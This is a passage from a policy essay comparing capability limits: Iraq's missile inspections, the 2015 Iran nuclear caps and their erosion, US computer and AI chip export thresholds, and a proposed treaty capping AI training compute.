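| Liquid-fuel missiles no wider than 600 millimetres | Space for extra fuel or a second engine |
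| No use of SA-2 parts in missiles aimed at ground targets | Reuse of a foreign engine that Iraq could not make itself |
| No tests of SA-2 engines with shut-off valves or longer burn times | Conversion of an anti-aircraft engine for longer flights |
| Mixers for solid fuel no larger than 210 litres | Production of large solid-fuel motors |

Iraq could legally own the SA-2, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile. The width rule dates from 1994, when Iraq disclosed a plan to widen one of its missiles from 500 to 750 millimetres. UNSCOM replied by letter that a missile with a range under 150 kilometres did not need to be so wide. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, quoted the letter. The Institute for Science and International Security gives a second reason. Before 1991 Iraq had been designing a nuclear warhead 800 millimetres across, which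 inspectors judged would not fit on a missile narrower than 600.

Like other proxies, the width rule could prohibit harmless designs. Iraqi engineers wanted a wider missile partly because the narrow one was unstable in flight. But an inspector could check the width with a tape measure, while checking the range required test data and debate among experts.

The mixer rule shows how a limit on equipment can slow a weapons programme. The motor of the solid-fuel Al Fatah missile needed five batches of fuel, and Iraq had trouble making good motors that way. UNMOVIC's *The development of Iraq's missile capabilities* (2003) attributes this mainly to the uneven quality of the raw materials.

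Inspectors watched engine and flight tests, installed cameras, searched documents and computers, tagged missile parts and tracked imports. They missed some violations at first. In 1995 Iraq admitted making banned rocket engines and misreporting the number and purpose of its missile tests, according to the Federation of American Scientists. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* says Iraq also hid some banned missile projects in 1992 and 1993, but stopped them once the monitoring system was fully working.

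Iraq never formally accepted the added design rules, but it produced no missile that broke them until inspectors withdrew in December 1998. UNMOVIC thought Iraq had the technical ability to exceed the range limit during those years and held back because of the monitoring. UNMOVIC was judging its own system and its predecessor's, but senior Iraqis also said in interviews that the inspections had deterred them. One was Hussein Kamel, who ran Iraq's weapons industry before he defected in 1995.

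### The Al Samoud 2

The UN had no weapons inspectors in Iraq for nearly four years after December 1998. During that time Iraq developed the Al Samoud 2, a liquid-fuel missile whose 760-millimetre diameter and SA-2 engine broke two of the design rules. Iraq imported about 380 of the engines without telling the UN and took more from its own anti-aircraft missiles.

Iraq let inspectors return in November 2002, under threat of an American invasion, and gave them the results of its own test flights. In January, Blix (2003) told the Security Council in *An Update on Inspection* that the Al Samoud 2 had flown up to 183 kilometres and the Al Fatah up to 161. Aita reported in *Iraqi Missiles Reported to Exceed U.N. Limits*, a US government news report, that 13 of 40 Al Samoud 2 tests had exceeded the limit.

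Dawn's *Iraq may lose Al Samoud II* reports Iraq's reply that some missiles had flown too far because they were lighter without a warhead or guidance system. This explanation was physically plausible but did not help Iraq legally, because the monitoring plan covered any missile that could exceed the limit, regardless of payload.

Blix asked experts from China, France, Germany, Ukraine, Britain and the United States to assess Iraq's missiles. They had computer simulations from four countries, all based on Iraq's data. The experts all agreed that both versions of the Al Samoud 2 could fly farther than the 150-kilometre limit. They could not decide about the Al Fatah, which Iraq said had a range of 144 kilometres, without more information. Cases close to the limit were the hardest to judge, as with nuclear tests near 150 kilotons.

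The extra range had some military value. The Washington Institute analyst estimated that with a range of 183 kilometres, Iraq could hide the missile in an area nearly 50 per cent larger and still threaten the same target. The wider body was potentially more important because it had room for two engines side by side. Inspectors found no evidence that Iraq was trying to fit two engines.

Iraq had also improved its weapons in ways that the range limit allowed. It extended one rocket's range from 50 to 70 kilometres and worked on satellite navigation for better accuracy. It modified an anti-ship cruise missile that originally had a range of 95 kilometres, and the modified missile flew exactly 150 kilometres, the maximum allowed, in a test.

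The UN inspectorate ordered Iraq to begin destroying its Al Samoud 2 missiles by 1 March 2003, along with their warheads, associated engines, production equipment and software (Blix, 2003, *Text of Chief U.N. Inspector's Letter*). Iraq complied. "We are not watching the breaking of toothpicks," Blix told the Security Council that month, in a speech reproduced on the website Al-Bab.

By 17 March Iraq had destroyed 72 missiles and 47 warheads under supervision, according to a joint UN statement published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2003). The inspectors left the next day, and the American-led invasion began on 19 March. Half the declared warheads and 98 per cent of the engines were still intact, according to Blix's *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* (2003).

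The Al Samoud 2 violated the missile limit, but Iraq was destroying these missiles when the war began. The United States and Britain had argued for war mainly on the ground that Iraq had chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. The invasion therefore does not show that the missile limit was unenforceable. Inspectors had found no evidence that the weapons programmes had continued or resumed, and American searchers found no stockpiles afterwards.

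But UNMOVIC credits outside military, political and economic pressure for much of what the inspections achieved, and says that Iraq exploited disagreements among the Security Council's permanent members. The promise to lift sanctions was also a weak incentive. Iraq complained that inspectors would always want more and that sanctions would never end. Blix blamed Iraq for the delay, because it had withheld cooperation in 1991 and destroyed weapons without witnesses. Both arguments have merit, since destroying the evidence had made it very hard for Iraq to prove that nothing was left, and the resolution did not state how much proof would be enough.

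### The caps in the 2015 Iran deal

Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that most readily sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons need about 90. The same centrifuges can produce both, so inspectors cannot tell a peaceful plant from a military one by its machines alone.

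Iran agreed to limit its enrichment in July 2015, in a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. In return, the other parties lifted many of their sanctions. The deal took effect in January 2016.

| | Before the deal | Cap | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | Nearly 20 per cent until early 2014 | 3.67 per cent | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |
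| Centrifuges enriching uranium | About 19,000 installed, not all running | 5,060 of the oldest type, all at Natanz | 10 years |
| Underground plant at Fordow | Enriching uranium | No enrichment | 15 years |
| Research on better centrifuges | Several advanced types in testing | Small tests that built up no stock of enriched uranium | Looser after about 8½ years, with most limits ending after 10 |

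The uranium limit was measured as uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use. Other parts of the deal blocked the plutonium route to a bomb.

The negotiators set the caps by working backwards from a target breakout time, an idea that researchers have since applied to limits on AI. For Iran, breakout time meant the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Building a usable weapon would take longer. Before the deal, the Obama administration estimated Iran's breakout time at two or three months. It wanted at least a year for the deal's first ten years, to give other governments more time to respond with sanctions or force.

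In simplified form, the calculation is

breakout time = enrichment work still to do ÷ work the centrifuges can do per month

The caps on enrichment level and stockpile meant that Iran would have to start from a small amount of low-enriched uranium, which left it a lot of enrichment work to do before it had enough weapons-grade material for a bomb. The caps on centrifuges and research limited how fast it could do that work. No single cap would have been enough. A country with little enriched uranium but tens of thousands of centrifuges could still get there quickly, and so could a country with few centrifuges but a large stock already close to weapons grade.

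The calculation also shows why a limit as low as 3.67 per cent mattered. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. To reach 3.67 per cent, a plant has to remove about 810 of the other atoms, leaving roughly 190 in total. To reach 90 per cent, it then has to remove only about 180 more. This ignores the uranium-235 lost in the waste, but the pattern is right. Policy analysts usually estimate that about two-thirds or more of the work needed to make weapons-grade material has been done once uranium is reactor-grade, and about nine-tenths once it reaches 20 per cent.

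A country with a stock of low-enriched uranium has therefore already done part of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. The deal's limit of 300 kilograms was well below the amount Iran would have needed as starting material for one bomb. In December 2015 Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia.

### Continuous monitoring and three years of compliance

The IAEA, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, monitored compliance. Its inspectors had daily access to Natanz. Instruments on the pipes there measured the enrichment level continuously, and electronic seals reported any tampering.

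Iran had built enrichment plants in secret before, so the agency also watched the supply chain. It could monitor Iran's production of uranium concentrate for 25 years and its manufacture of key centrifuge parts for 20. To enrich uranium secretly, Iran would have needed a hidden plant and hidden sources of both uranium and centrifuges.

Inspectors could also ask to visit undeclared sites. If Iran objected, the deal allowed up to 24 days to settle the dispute. Critics said this gave Iran time to clean up a site, which was a reasonable worry for small experiments without nuclear material. Uranium, however, leaves traces that are hard to remove completely. The IAEA later found such traces at undeclared sites in Iran, and the dispute over them continued after the deal ended.

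The IAEA regularly reported that Iran was within the limits on enrichment, stockpile and centrifuges. Twice in 2016, Iran slightly exceeded a separate limit on heavy water, which certain reactors use, and sent the surplus abroad. The agency was still reporting compliance when President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018 and began restoring sanctions. He objected to the expiry dates, the inspection rules and the lack of limits on Iran's missiles.

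### From the caps to the 2025 strikes

Iran kept to the main caps for another fourteen months while the European governments tried to preserve some of the economic benefits. It then exceeded them in steps, most of which it announced in advance:

- In July 2019 it exceeded both the 300-kilogram and the 3.67 per cent limits.
- By January 2020 it had stopped observing the limits on research, Fordow and the number of centrifuges.
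- In January 2021 it began enriching to 20 per cent, and in April to 60 per cent.

Monitoring shrank at the same time. In February 2021 Iran ended the extra inspections under the deal, and in June 2022 it removed many of the agency's cameras. Inspectors could still measure the uranium at declared plants, but they lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making. After a long gap the agency could not reconstruct the missing records, so it could not rule out that Iran was keeping spare machines at a secret site.

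By July 2024 Iran's breakout time was probably one or two weeks, according to Secretary of State Antony Blinken. Just before the 2025 strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. By the agency's usual measure, that would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further (The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*).

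On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations over the unexplained uranium traces, not the caps in the 2015 deal. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors planned to visit on the 13th. Israel began bombing Iran that day, and inspectors have never seen the plant, according to Weiss (2026) in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*. The United States joined the attack on 22 June.

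The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating and ended most of the remaining monitoring. Inspectors had visited Iranian facilities almost daily until the attacks, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Iran's parliament then passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) lists Iran's reasons as safety concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks.

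In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany triggered the deal's "snapback" procedure. Any party could complain that Iran was seriously violating the deal, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not stop the sanctions. They came back in late September, three weeks before the procedure would have expired. Iran, Russia and China called the move invalid.

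### The position in late 2026

The IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites by November 2025. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and a ceasefire followed on 8 April. In June, Iran and the United States agreed on a memorandum to end the war. The memorandum called on Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, and offered to waive sanctions but not permanently end them, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026).

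The memorandum gave the two governments 60 days to negotiate a final nuclear agreement. Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) reports that this period ended on 17 August without an agreement. The memorandum broke down over control of the Strait of Hormuz, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

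In September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Russia and China can veto any new sanctions, according to AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). In November Iran ruled out sending its enriched uranium abroad, International Business Times' *Iran says its enriched uranium will stay in the country* (2026) reports. Iran's foreign minister said in early December that the country was not considering leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Tiền Phong's *Thổ Nhĩ Kỳ cáo buộc Israel cản trở giải quyết bất đồng*.

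Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the IAEA inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the preceding quarter. The agency believes that more than 200 kilograms of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent is still at one site, but it cannot check. It also cannot locate about 8,600 kilograms of less-enriched uranium.

### Whether the caps or the politics failed

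Supporters of the deal say that its caps worked until the United States abandoned it. The timing strongly supports this, since Iran stayed within its enrichment limits for about three and a half years, including more than a year after the withdrawal. Its first breaches were small and public, and looked more like bargaining than an attempt to build a bomb. The monitoring also worked, since foreign governments knew almost at once when Iran crossed each limit.

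Critics reply that a useful ceiling has to last through a change of government. Iran dismantled about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges but put them in monitored storage instead of destroying them, and it kept its engineers. Within six years of the American withdrawal, Iran's breakout time was far shorter than before the deal.

Part of the weakness was in the deal itself. President Obama had not submitted it to the Senate as a treaty, where it had little chance of approval, so his successor could withdraw from it on his own authority. UN sanctions could return automatically if Iran broke the deal, but Iran's main remedy for an American breach was to stop observing the caps, so the political failure led directly to the loss of the technical limits.

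Critics also object that the limits were temporary by design. If everyone had kept to the deal, the limit on centrifuge numbers would have ended in January 2026, and Iran planned to start replacing its old centrifuges with better ones soon afterwards. The caps on enrichment level and stockpile would have lasted until January 2031, but the breakout time would have started shrinking before then. Obama said in April 2015 that it could fall almost to zero by years 13 to 15, though the State Department then said he had been describing what would happen without a deal.

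The permitted research made this problem worse, because Iran could use the years under the caps to learn how to build and run better centrifuges, and no later agreement could take that knowledge away. Supporters answer that Iran would never have accepted permanent limits that applied to no other country, just as Japan had come to resent its smaller share of warships. Some obligations had no expiry date, including Iran's promise never to seek nuclear weapons. Negotiators could also have used the years gained to work out a successor agreement.

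The objection is right about what the deal would have allowed after 2026, but it does not explain the collapse. None of the enrichment caps had expired when the United States left or when Iran first exceeded them. The expiry dates contributed indirectly by giving American opponents of the deal one of their best arguments for leaving. Iraq's missile limit had no expiry date, and Iraq broke it within four years of the inspectors' departure.

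The strikes may have set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium more than the caps did, at least for a time. But under the caps, inspectors could weigh Iran's stock and check it against the 300-kilogram limit. Since June 2025 they have been unable to verify how much enriched uranium Iran has or where it is, so nobody outside Iran can calculate its breakout time with much confidence.

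## Export limits on computers and AI chips

Unlike the limits on Iraq and Iran, which restricted what each country could build, American export rules for computers restrict what certain foreign buyers can obtain. American companies can still build computers as fast as they can make them, so the rules do not cap the technology itself. But the rules set fixed numerical thresholds in a field where performance improves exponentially, and a ceiling on AI would have to do the same.

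For much of the Cold War the United States and its allies controlled almost every computer sold to communist countries. That became impractical in the 1980s, when manufacturers around the world were selling millions of personal computers. Governments then concentrated on supercomputers, which came mainly from American and Japanese companies. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the US government, describes how the United States and Japan agreed in 1984 to coordinate sales of about ten named machines. In 1991 the two governments replaced the list with a numerical performance threshold.

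### A limit that doubled every year

The export limit on computers was set in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Engineers calculated a computer's MTOPS from its design, mainly from how many operations its processors could do each second and how long the numbers in those operations were. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a study for Congress, traces how the limit rose for buyers in countries such as China and Russia.

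| Date | Licence needed above (MTOPS) | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | To replace the list of named machines |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Newer technology, and more exports |
| January 1996 | 7,000, or 2,000 for military users | Slower machines were becoming impossible to control |
| July 1999 (announced) | 12,300, or 6,500 for military users | Rapid technical change |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian users | Rapid technical change |
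| August 2000 | 28,000 for all users | Rapid technical change |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Buyers could link slower machines together |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would soon be common |

Pressure from manufacturers drove many of these changes. When President Clinton visited the computer maker Silicon Graphics in 1993, an employee asked him to raise the limit because the company's workstations now exceeded it. Clinton's officials wanted a limit of 2,000 MTOPS, but Japan would accept only 1,500.

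From 1992 to 2002 the limit rose nearly a thousandfold, doubling about once a year. By 2004 an ordinary new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the threshold that defined a supercomputer in 1992.

Even a generous limit does not last long against growth like this. Suppose performance doubles every 18 months and a government sets the limit at ten times the speed of an ordinary machine. Ordinary machines will reach it in

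1.5 years × log₂(10) ≈ 5 years

An export limit set at a hundred times the performance of an ordinary computer lasts ten years, and each further factor of ten adds only five more. Once ordinary computers reach the limit, the government must raise it or start requiring export licenses for office computers.

In 2006 the government changed both the limit and the way it measured computer performance. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old formula gave inflated scores to processors that worked on short, less precise numbers. The new formula counted only additions and multiplications on numbers at least 64 bits long, the kind used in scientific simulation. Officials set the new limit at 0.75 weighted teraflops, where a teraflop is a trillion such operations per second.

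### The lowest controllable level

Goodman and his colleagues tried to work out which limits a government could enforce. Nobody can keep track of small, cheap computers that dealers sell by the thousand, but a huge machine that only its maker can install is much easier to follow. The study defined the "lower bound of controllability" as the performance of the fastest computer that governments cannot control. A limit set below this level burdens sellers without keeping the machines from anyone. If a restricted country can build something faster itself, the lower bound is higher.

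The study put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. It projected that the bound would rise to about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997, and to more than 16,000 before the end of the decade. These estimates depended on judgements about a machine's size, its price, the number sold and how easily a buyer could add processors. They also allowed up to two years for a new model to spread through the market.

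The upper bound came from the military work the limit was meant to prevent. One group of applications, mostly in weapons research and design, began at about 7,000 MTOPS, and another, which included battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, began at about 10,000. In 1995 a useful limit could still be set between the two bounds, but the gap was shrinking. The lower bound rises as computers improve, while the computing power needed for a given military task stays the same or falls as software improves. Once the lower bound passes what a task requires, no export limit can prevent that task. American engineers had designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer rated at only 958 MTOPS, well below the study's lower bound.

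Goodman and colleagues therefore recommended recalculating both bounds at least once a year. They also doubted that the system would last, because makers were starting to build supercomputers from the same mass-market processors used in workstations.

### The auditors' objections

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, criticised almost every increase. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the Stanford study had offered no empirical evidence that the machines were uncontrollable and had used vague criteria, such as putting the number of units at which tracking became difficult anywhere from 200 to several thousand. It also found that countries such as China could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from other suppliers without restrictions. Officials could not explain why they had set the limit for military users at 2,000 MTOPS when the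 study they relied on called everything below 4,000 uncontrollable.

The 1996 change also left exporters to judge whether a buyer was civilian or military, and the number of licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Seventeen computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the whole system ineffective, because buyers could link uncontrolled computers into clusters. Engineers had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, when the limit on a single machine was 28,000. Yet GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) criticised the government for raising the limit to 190,000 too soon. The President's report had named ten companies as makers of the new 32-processor servers, but only one was producing them.

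These two criticisms are compatible. A cluster was harder to run than a finished supercomputer because its owners had to schedule jobs and move data without the maker's software. The limit could therefore still delay a foreign weapons laboratory and make its work harder, even if it could not stop the laboratory from getting the computing power.

But the 2002 audit also found that machines at or below the limit of 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98 per cent of the US Defense Department's own computing needs, so the limit by then protected little. Defence officials told the auditors that the limit was based on the market and on what the administration thought it could control, not on military uses.

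Checks on exported machines were weak too. China did not allow any until 1998, and by early 2002 more than 700 had still not been done. Inspectors who visited could confirm where a computer was, but not what it was calculating.

### The first AI chip limits and the chips built under them

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the chips used to train AI models and computers containing those chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes these rules, said it wanted to restrict China's ability to buy or make advanced chips "critical for military advantage".

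Under the first version, a chip needed a licence only if it scored at least 4,800 for processing power and could also exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips. The score was the chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100, for example, could do 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scored 312 × 16, or about 5,000. Officials had stopped counting operations on short numbers in 2006, but the new formula counted them again because most AI computation uses them. The speed of data exchange matters because a large training run is split among thousands of chips.

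The A100 was just over the first threshold and exactly on the second. Within weeks Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. It later sold a similarly modified version of the faster H100, called the H800. Both modified chips complied with the rule. Nvidia gave up as little as it could on the capped quantity and kept the rest of the chips' performance, much as navies had built cruisers right up to the 10,000-ton limit.

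A year later the Bureau removed the data-exchange test. Its new rule, published in the Federal Register as *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), required a licence for any chip with a score of 4,800 or more. The rule also added a test of "performance density", the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this second test, a company could have sold several small, powerful chips in place of one large one. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes a "grey zone" of less powerful chips that sellers had to report before exporting. The rule extended licensing to more than 40 other countries, partly to stop goods reaching China through them.

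Nvidia then designed the H20, with a score of 2,368, below the 2,400 at which one part of the grey zone began, and a density of about 2.9, below the 3.2 at which the other part began. The H20 had only about 15 per cent of the H100's processing power, so it was much worse for training. But it could read from its memory faster than the H100, and memory speed often determines how quickly a chip can run a large finished model (inference). The limit was a far better measure of a chip's usefulness for training than for inference, just as inference was becoming more important to what AI models could do.

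### Loosening and tightening, 2024–2026

In December 2024 the Bureau restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, the stated aims were to delay China's development of advanced AI and hinder its domestic chip industry.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have gone much further by requiring licences worldwide and capping the total computing power that many countries could import. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists an exemption for small orders, up to a combined score of 26.9 million per recipient each year, which is about 1,700 H100s. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but kept the existing limits on China, according to Mondaq's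 *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

In April that year the government began requiring a licence to sell the H20 to China, but in July it said it would grant licences. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from those sales. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's processing power, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 per cent of the revenue.

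The following month the Bureau agreed to consider licences case by case for chips that scored below 21,000 and stayed under a limit on memory speed. AMD's MI325X scores about 20,900. As with the 190,000 MTOPS limit, officials seem to have chosen a number that fitted existing products. The score limit was about ten times its 2023 level because the government had changed its mind about what China should be allowed to buy, not because computers had become ten times faster.

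### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Buyers who cannot get chips legally can smuggle them. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because chips are hard to monitor once they leave the factory. American prosecutors have documented smaller amounts. In December 2025 they announced a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, on the same day that Trump approved sales of the H200.

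Renting chips was easier than importing them, and for years it appeared to be legal. A Chinese company could use chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that providing computing power as a service was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American AI chips, as operators built data centres to serve Chinese customers.

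A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will give a company based in China, or in certain other countries, access to chips with a combined score of more than 12 million, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That score is equal to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

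The rule also covers chips already installed. Operators that exceed the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence, and suppliers must ask whether a data centre's customers are Chinese, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A refusal to answer counts as a warning sign. Exports of the chips themselves to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need licences, with an exception for some American companies.

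The threshold limits the computing power a customer can use at once, but not the total it can use over time. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed for a year, 750 H100s would perform about 10²⁵ FLOP, close to half of what outside researchers estimate OpenAI used to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. The rule adds together the computing power of data centres that share work, so a customer cannot get around the limit by splitting one training run among them. But a company could apparently rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected operators and run finished models on each operator's chips.

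Enforcement will depend heavily on what operators know about their customers. The legal basis is also uncertain. The Bureau now says its 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals, although it had earlier asked Congress for authority over remote access.

### Whether the limits slowed Chinese developers

Critics say the limits encouraged China to build substitutes. Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said they had cut his company's share of the Chinese market from about 95 per cent to 50. Nvidia had an interest in selling more chips, but the argument has a precedent in India. In the late 1980s the Indian Weather Bureau had a Cray supercomputer under safeguards so strict that other Indian scientists could not use it. Partly for that reason, Indian engineers built their own parallel machines. By 1995 they had installed more than 30 of one family, some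 of them abroad. But these machines used Western processors that anyone could buy, while Chinese companies need substitutes for the processors themselves, which are much harder to make.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek is the critics' other main example. It reported in December 2024 that it had trained a highly capable model, V3, in under two months on 2,048 H800s. This shows how much good methods can achieve with limited hardware. But Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 rule, so DeepSeek's success is also evidence that the first limit was poorly designed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said earlier that year that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

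Other evidence suggests that the limits hurt Chinese companies. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the Bureau, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would be able to make no more than 200,000 of them that year. He was defending his agency's policy, but Chinese companies probably would not have smuggled and rented American chips if domestic ones had been as good and as plentiful.

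The limits made computing power scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers, which probably both slowed them down and gave them a reason to invest in better methods and domestic chips. The delay is very hard to estimate because the rules kept changing and Chinese developers could also learn from American models. But the limits did not hold Chinese AI at a fixed level. DeepSeek trained V3 more than two years after the first rule, on chips that the rule allowed.

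## A proposed limit on AI training compute

Export rules restrict who can buy fast chips, but they don't limit how capable the models trained on them may be. As of December 2026, no capability ceiling for AI is in force.

President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary pact, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of checks that the companies say they should have: internal controls, a team that tests those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Basu's (2026) *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no legal force, and Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*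 points out that it leaves the companies' commercial incentives unchanged.

In November Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). On 30 November Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei outlined legislation that would let the government block unsafe models. It might also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further, banning superintelligence permanently and pausing the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils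 bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) says the bill is unlikely to pass Congress.

### The institute's draft agreement

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, wrote a full draft treaty with a numerical ceiling in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). The United States and China would adopt it first, and other countries would join. The researchers define superintelligence as an AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. MIRI expects that building one with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. The treaty would halt progress well short of that, possibly for decades, while researchers look for ways to make such systems safe.

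| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed only with inspectors' approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

Before starting a training run in the monitored range, a developer would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. The developer could use only training methods from an approved list. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

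The separate limit on further training deals with existing models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and had released many of them for anyone to download. A treaty could not recall those copies, but it could try to stop anyone from greatly improving them. People could keep using existing models, including those above the limit. The draft therefore freezes existing models and sets a lower ceiling for new ones. The frozen models will be more capable if governments take longer to sign.

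Governments would also have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility. They would have 120 days to register these clusters and would update the register at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the computers of a well-funded university laboratory. Under favourable assumptions, that many chips would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP, ten weeks to perform 10²³ and two years to perform 10²⁴. A legal, unregistered cluster could therefore hardly reach the main limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a useful time, but its owner could break the 10²³ limit on further training of existing models. The proposal allows for the possibility that the cluster limit may have to fall to eight H100s, which would only double the time needed to reach 10²³ FLOP to about five months.

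Two bodies would control the thresholds. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would act by consensus. Under it, a Coalition Technical Body would propose changes to the thresholds, which either government could veto. In an emergency, the technical body's director could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

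### Why compute, and why 10²⁴

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but they chose to limit training compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. If the treaty relied on capability tests, a developer would discover that a model was over the limit only once the model existed. Governments would then have to control every copy and its use. A developer can, however, calculate compute in advance from the number of chips, their speed and the planned running time. The technical body would still test models trained within the limits, and could use the results to propose new thresholds.

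Counting operations on short, less precise numbers caused trouble for export officials, and the draft also includes a rule for this. Developers would count either the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever was higher, so switching to a shorter format would not halve the total.

The proposal presents its numbers as best guesses. It sets the main limit at 10²⁴ FLOP because models trained below that with 2025 methods were expected to be safe, and to leave a margin for better methods. DeepSeek had used about three times as much, 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, to train V3 on export-compliant chips. The limit is thus lower than what developers were already using, whereas the Washington treaty's battleship limit was close to a freeze.

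### Other proposed levels

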